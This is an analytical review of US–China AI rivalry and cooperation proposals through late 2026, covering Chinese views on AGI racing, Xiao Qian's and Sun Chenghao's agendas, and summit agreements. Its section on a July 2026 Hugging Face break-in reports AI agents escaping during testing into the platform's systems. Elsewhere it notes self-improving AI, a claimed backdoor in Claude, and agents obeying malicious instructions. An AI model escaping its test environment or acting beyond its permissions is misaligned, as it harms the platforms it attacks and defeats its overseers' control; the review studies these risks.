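His claim that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI was out of date when it appeared, because the five-year plan adopted three months earlier includes a line about exploring paths to AGI. Trivium China, a consultancy, calls this the first explicit reference in a major national policy document. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a *People's Daily* article interpreted it that way after the Politburo used it in 2023. That reading is harder to defend now because the plan lists general-purpose models as a separate item, as Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

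Many Chinese companies don't fit his picture either. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 on whether China is racing to AGI, the "Believer" quotes Moonshot's chief executive calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have the same goal. Remler calls it a caricature to say that Chinese developers focus on applications and avoid building ever larger models.

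Local governments have AGI policies as well. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have announced initiatives that pool computing power and data for research on large models. Beijing also has an institute devoted to AGI, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020. According to its brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards AGI", 2026), BIGAI set up a national key laboratory with Peking University in 2023. The city government mentioned BIGAI's AI character, a little girl called Tong Tong, in its 2024 work report. However, ChinaTalk's "Skeptic" notes that the details of the local policies are mostly about healthcare, public services and city management.

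Qian's research supports a modified version of Lu's argument. Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, which suits a country with many factories and robots. American companies put more faith in AI that writes code and helps build its own successor. But the Chinese approach grew mainly out of the work of scientists and companies, and partly out of a shortage of chips. It entered the national plan late, so Lu gives the state too much credit for designing it. The two approaches also overlap. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code.

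### Whether China is racing

Several Western scholars go further than Lu and argue that only the United States is racing to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) that the actual race was between American companies. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that the leadership had not made it a national priority. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers.

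Their best evidence is spending. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for the AI industry over five years, or about $28 billion a year, some of it meant for robots, drones and new materials. ChinaTalk reports that the American Stargate project alone aimed to spend $100 billion a year on computing power. Chip supply is only part of the explanation. China added an estimated 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several of the largest clusters, but spread them over many small data centres. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy.

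These sources are not fully independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's account of how Silicon Valley promoted the race, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him on the same point. Some of the evidence is also old for this field. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November 2026 Zhipu was planning a "fully self-training" model and Tencent's chief AI scientist was speaking openly about AI that improves itself.

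The ambitions of Chinese companies do not amount to a state-led race to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". That weakens the case for an American crash programme to reach AGI first. It is less reassuring about the technology itself, since a private company could reach AGI without a national campaign.

### Chinese writers who accept rivalry

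In the same collection as Lu's essay, Qi Haotian of Peking University describes military AI as a real contest. He writes that neither country will give up an advantage voluntarily, which produces "a classic zero-sum dynamic". Fu had argued in her 2020 exchange with John Allen that technology should not be pushed into such a situation, but in Qi's view military AI is already in one.

He also thinks that both countries could "win the race but lose security". The two claims are consistent because one side can gain a military advantage only at the other's expense, but faster weapons that leave less time for human judgement can make both sides less safe. Qi adds that the situation is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, because China and the United States both hope to use AI to change the balance in their favour. Reassurance alone would therefore not end the competition.

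Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often meets government officials, wants China to win the AI market in the rest of the world. In *China's AI Strategy*, a translation of an essay he published in Chinese in September 2025, he argues that data and cash flow will ultimately decide the contest with the United States. More than six billion people live outside the two countries, and he argues that whichever country's AI learns from their data and earns money from them will improve faster. He therefore urges Beijing to spread Chinese AI, including military systems, to other countries with a "land-grabbing" mentality, using subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure and accepting losses if necessary. He compares the free release of Chinese models to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside".

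Parts of the essay are weak. Di attributes Chinese success in algorithms to inborn ethnic talent, and he cites companies that found AI slower than human programmers, a claim that now looks outdated. But he was writing for Chinese readers, so his essay is better evidence of domestic thinking than an appeal to Americans would be. Others have expressed similar views. In August 2026 China Electronics News (2026), an industry newspaper, described AI competition as an all-round contest between industrial ecosystems and called for China to win the initiative in it.

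Di's essay also complicates one of Xiao's later arguments. In an August 2026 article that CISS republished as *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao contrasted countries that treat AI as a strategic asset with those, like China, that treat it as a global public good. She mentioned open models and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Di also recommends open models, but as a way to capture markets, so the same policy can come from either generosity or rivalry. Poorer countries may benefit in both cases.

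State media usually give a simpler version, in which only Washington is at fault. In Chen's *Global Times* article, a Fudan University scholar warns against a "winner-takes-all approach led by the US", and an industry analyst says America cannot hold back China's progress. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a guest article by Edemilson Paraná in *Beijing Review*, is more balanced. He argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then lead Washington to tighten the restrictions.

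### The strongest American reply

In his report for CNAS, Remler argues that Americans should judge Chinese models by what they can do. A Chinese system that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous even if an American one is better. This argument is hard to answer because it does not depend on China racing to AGI, or even catching up. Remler considers keeping as large a lead as possible a more useful goal than "winning the AI race", but thinks that even this goal obscures part of the problem.

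He describes three areas of danger:

- Military and cyber power. Procurement records show the Chinese military adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, at least partly for intelligence work. Chinese models can already help with individual stages of a cyberattack.
- Information. US government testers asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. In Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 repeated Communist Party talking points in 9.3 per cent of its answers, and a version released four months later did so in 25.7 per cent.
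- Economic dependence. Foreign companies and ministries that build their systems around cheap Chinese models may find it costly to switch, which gives Beijing leverage.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Fu defended this openness in 2025, arguing that it helps people find safety flaws sooner, though Yoshua Bengio told her that bad actors could misuse such models. Remler sides with Bengio. An American company can ban a hacker who uses its service, but nobody can switch off a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards cheaply.

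Remler is right that China need not be ahead to be dangerous, and Lu's two paths don't address that point. Remler's evidence is less convincing about what the Party intends. He reports, for instance, that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions. That vulnerability endangers anyone who uses them, including many Chinese companies and agencies, and looks more like poor engineering than a plan. Open American models share some of the weaknesses he lists.

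He dismisses advocates of safety cooperation as "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety to increase its power. But he also warns that terrorists and criminals could exploit Chinese models, which Beijing has its own reasons to fear. His evidence here supports Xiao's claim that the two countries share interests. The tighter export controls he favours might slow Chinese developers, but they would also increase the mistrust she describes.

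### Whether the leader could stay ahead

Much of the case for racing rests on the fear that one country could gain an AGI lead that no rival could undo. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls this the "decisive strategic advantage" thesis. The usual mechanism is self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at research builds one that is even better at it. If each round takes less time than the one before, a lead of a few months could come to represent decades of ordinary progress. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that the leading country could then find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a perfect missile defence, and so escape nuclear retaliation.

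They also report two doubts. The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal the advantage. Remler's figures give the second doubt some support. Chinese models have stayed 3 to 12 months behind the best American models for two years, partly because their developers train them on the outputs of American models. But most of that record comes from a time when people still did most AI research, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if machines took over the work.

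The Chinese authors give different answers. Di doubts that the sudden leap will ever come and suspects that AI will keep approaching it without arriving, but he believes a country could gain a lasting advantage through markets and data. Lu thinks it is very uncertain when, or whether, anyone will achieve AGI. Qi takes the military fear seriously but sees it as a source of instability, because a country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel it must "use it or lose it". Rendall and colleagues agree that such fears, even if unfounded, could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

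Fu's answer to Kissinger raises a problem for anyone who does expect a sudden leap. The faster AI improves itself, the more a lead would be worth, but the less time its makers would have to make sure they could control it. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals that conflict with people's and threaten human survival. The journal did not call for a slowdown, according to jacquesthibs, and some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

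## Since May 2026: proposals for cooperation and the return of official talks

Chinese and American officials were talking about AI again by the time *Qiushi* printed its warning about an intelligence explosion. Trump and Xi had agreed to restart official talks when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no agenda, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". He said they could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after eighteen.

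AI was among the critical issues that the two presidents touched on only lightly at the summit, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The 2024 meeting in Geneva was a poor precedent. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A second attempt needed an agenda that both sides wanted, and several Chinese scholars proposed one.

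### What Chinese scholars want the governments to do

Xiao Qian's proposals are the most detailed. In May she called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and asked for technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises in which officials work through an imagined crisis, and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, expanded this into an agenda in September. She took its three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio:

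- Misuse by non-state actors. The governments would work together against terrorists and criminals who use AI, and make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible. They would also identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.
- Malfunctions. A joint technical working group would meet regularly to compare methods of evaluation, testing before release and incident reporting.
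- Systemic risks. The governments would discuss child protection, employment and education, which she thinks may be the least politically sensitive topics.

Xiao considers misuse the most promising area for early cooperation. Acting against terrorists would require little sacrifice from either government, but a negative list or a list of protected infrastructure would be harder because it would also restrict the governments' own hackers. In 2015 the two countries promised not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in ChinaTalk that the promise was short-lived and unenforceable. It depended on a hacker's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

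Her most practical suggestion is for agencies in both countries to name contact points for AI emergencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. If a faulty AI agent attacked a foreign network, officials in the targeted country would know whom to ask about it, though the contact points would not prevent the attack.

Xiao also faults both governments. She writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a threat and adding new restrictions. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not published a clear agenda or objectives, so the United States has shaped much of the discussion. Scholars at leading Beijing institutes rarely say this in public. The foreign ministry's announcement in May gave little detail, which supports her point.

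In his essay for the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao proposes building on the two governments' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He suggests asking other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the principle, and taking it to the United Nations. He would also extend it to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect, and have Track 2 experts begin working out which weapons those are.

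He also wants more precision about nuclear weapons, with experts breaking a weapons system down into steps, from deployment to decision, and looking for the risks that AI adds at each one. This would fill a gap, because the 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A false alarm from an AI system that scans radar data for incoming missiles could lead to a nuclear strike even if a person makes that decision. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and that both sides should consider AI's benefits there. He therefore calls for red lines within these systems but does not propose any.

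Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more concerned with the terms on which China would take part. AI Safety in China summarises the three conditions she set out on the second day of the summit:

- Reciprocity. Both sides would share incident reports and testing methods. China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone.
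- Bounded scope. Talks would cover high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. Governments should not use AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers.
- Openness. Developing countries must have a part in global AI governance.

Reciprocity is a reasonable demand, since any technical exchange between rivals would probably need it. The limit on scope is less neutral because it would protect China's open models, whose spread is one of the dangers American critics most want to discuss. Openness is hard to combine with the other two conditions, because governments that barely trust each other are unlikely to share details of a dangerous failure in front of many others.

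Sun tries to avoid that difficulty by denying that he wants a "G2", in which two powers would settle matters for everyone else. Analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank in Beijing, come closer to wanting one. They argued in May that only China and the United States can lead other countries towards an effective framework.

### Xue Lan and the organisation in Shanghai

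Xue Lan puts less hope in Washington. In a July interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, he said there was "little reason to expect more from it in this area at present", and that this made Chinese leadership all the more important. Two months earlier, he had joined a discussion of AI governance on Capitol Hill. His opinion may have changed since then, but he was also speaking to a different audience. According to Pekingnology, which translated the interview, he praised the Party's foresight after the newspaper's reporter repeatedly invited him to do so.

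Xue says that China is in the "leading group" of the new industrial revolution and has a responsibility to explore the way forward, as the leading countries did in earlier ones. He does not describe a race that China must win. He also expects a commercial return, saying that Chinese companies can find growth by building AI systems in poorer countries and can learn from the uses that people there invent. This is a gentler version of the strategy that Di Dongsheng recommends.

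Xue favours the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. His interviewer said that 29 countries, most of them developing, had responded to the Chinese initiative. Asia Times put the number of China's new AI partners at 28. Xue thinks the United Nations, with 193 members, has the legitimacy to set norms, and that WAICO can turn them into action. He calls it a misconception that WAICO is meant to replace the UN.

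Xiao writes that some Americans instead see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Xue himself says that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop the largest models. Without the United States as a member, WAICO can help other countries use AI, but it cannot set limits on American frontier models.

In the interview, Xue also warns strongly about loss of control, which he considers the most worrying kind of risk. He fears that AI could improve itself in a continuous cycle without human engineers, and says that this stage "must be avoided". When the reporter asked whether a pause in development could work, he described the danger but did not answer. Still, the Party's newspaper published his warning to Chinese readers about six weeks before the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

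### How experts rate the possible topics

Kimmel, now a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, tried to find out which topics would work in real diplomacy. He asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for official talks from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility was the chance that a dialogue between governments would make meaningful progress, and value was how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

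Seven of the raters were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in Track 2 dialogues. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could succeed. The former officials rated only two topics as more than 50 per cent feasible: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

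Four subjects did best when Kimmel combined feasibility with value:

- AI models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

These results support Xiao's decision to start with misuse and Sun's decision to build on the nuclear statement. The four do not include loss of control, which worries Xue most. That may be because a terrorist with a biological weapon is plainly a common enemy, while a discussion of how to control advanced models soon leads to how each country builds them.

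Kimmel's survey had only thirteen respondents, too few for small differences in the scores to mean much, and he found them through his own contacts and referrals. It also had no group of former Chinese officials, so its feasibility ratings are mostly outsiders' estimates of what Beijing would accept. The contrast between the groups is still informative. Respondents who had negotiated with the Chinese government expected less from it than those who had mainly met Chinese experts, and the proposals in this literature come from the same kind of experts.

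### Obstacles to cooperation

Xiao asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but they have done little to follow this advice. During the May summit period, a US House committee advanced a bill to align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, according to a commentary from Fudan University. The United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports again just before the leaders met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China also has new export controls on AI, though in late October AI Safety in China did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models.

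American experts disagree about how the talks should treat such controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend leaving them out and exchanging technical practices without negotiating anything. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any deal that would trade chips for safety promises. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and wants to combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. Pressure might give Beijing a reason to bargain, but it would also confirm a suspicion that Thorbecke found on a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, that safety talks are another attempt to contain the country.

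The dispute over copied models is equally bitter. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that China called the charge "groundless". Bessent, who had already raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, then led the American side in the AI talks. The dispute makes technical exchange harder because companies that suspect theft have little reason to explain how they test their models.

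There is suspicion on the Chinese side as well. China's national vulnerability database reported what it described as a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba told its employees to stop using the model, according to Xiao.

She also writes that researchers need to be able to disagree openly without fearing that a meeting will make later travel harder or harm their employers. She suggests meeting online or in third countries. She doesn't say who creates these risks, but Beijing's reported advice to AI leaders to avoid the United States suggests that Washington is not the only cause.

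Even officials who want to cooperate may lack the knowledge to do it. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap": companies and universities know most about frontier AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes a related point about divided bureaucracies. It argues that the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless some agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments from AI companies and researchers before the talks, as it did for a new US–China trade board.

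### The Hugging Face incident

Xiao's main example of why the two countries need each other is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She writes that an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the platform's systems during testing, and that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) helped contain it.

Her description understates the event, which Lim and Kok describe as an attack by an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. The larger number strengthens Xiao's argument about accidents, because hundreds of agents working together look much more like an organised attack than a single faulty program does.

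The Chinese model's role is less certain, and Xiao does not explain what it did. Even if she is right, the episode is weak evidence for cooperation between governments, because using an open model requires no contact with its developer or the Chinese government. The episode would better support Cai's view that security fears should not lead governments to restrict open-source models.

### What the governments agreed in September

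The first round of official talks took place in New York on 20 September, when Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok reported that he did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry said four days later that the AI dialogue had been held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Both leaders of the talks were therefore economic officials who were also negotiating tariffs. Thorbecke had recommended nearly the opposite, which was to insulate AI safety from the rest of the economic contest.

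Written commitments followed at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) compares the two governments' wording. Each announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, another round by or in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The only striking difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China's State Council wrote "AI". American readers could easily think, mistakenly, that the agreement concerns only machines far more capable than people.

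Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and afterwards he said he still intended to outpace China, SCSP reported. Xi said the two countries should jointly guard against the misuse of AI, which is close to Xiao's first category, but the published commitments include no joint work on preventing misuse.

The incident channel is the closest match to what the Chinese scholars had asked for. Sun said it could become the first US–China mechanism for managing an AI crisis and that it requires no prior trust, only that both countries admit they are vulnerable. The similarity does not show that Sun or Xiao influenced the result. Bessent described the proposal as American, and American researchers had similar ideas. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, gives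 such a dialogue four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting notification procedures, and reviewing incidents afterwards. The September announcements do not define an incident or describe how officials should report one.

Sun is right that a channel can work without trust, but both sides still have to answer it, and China has not always done so in past crises. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the US defence secretary tried a crisis phone line between the two militaries, and the Chinese side did not connect the call.

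### The spoken claims from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed superintelligence without defining it and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reported that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders there the same day, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. It is unclear whether officials held the second round of the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for November.

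Bessent made the most ambitious claim. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained such an agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the reported agreement would work.

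If both governments meant it, the promise would go well beyond Sun's proposal, which extends human control from nuclear weapons only to other strategic systems. But "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer with a few seconds to approve a target an AI system has chosen is involved in the decision but may have no real control over it.
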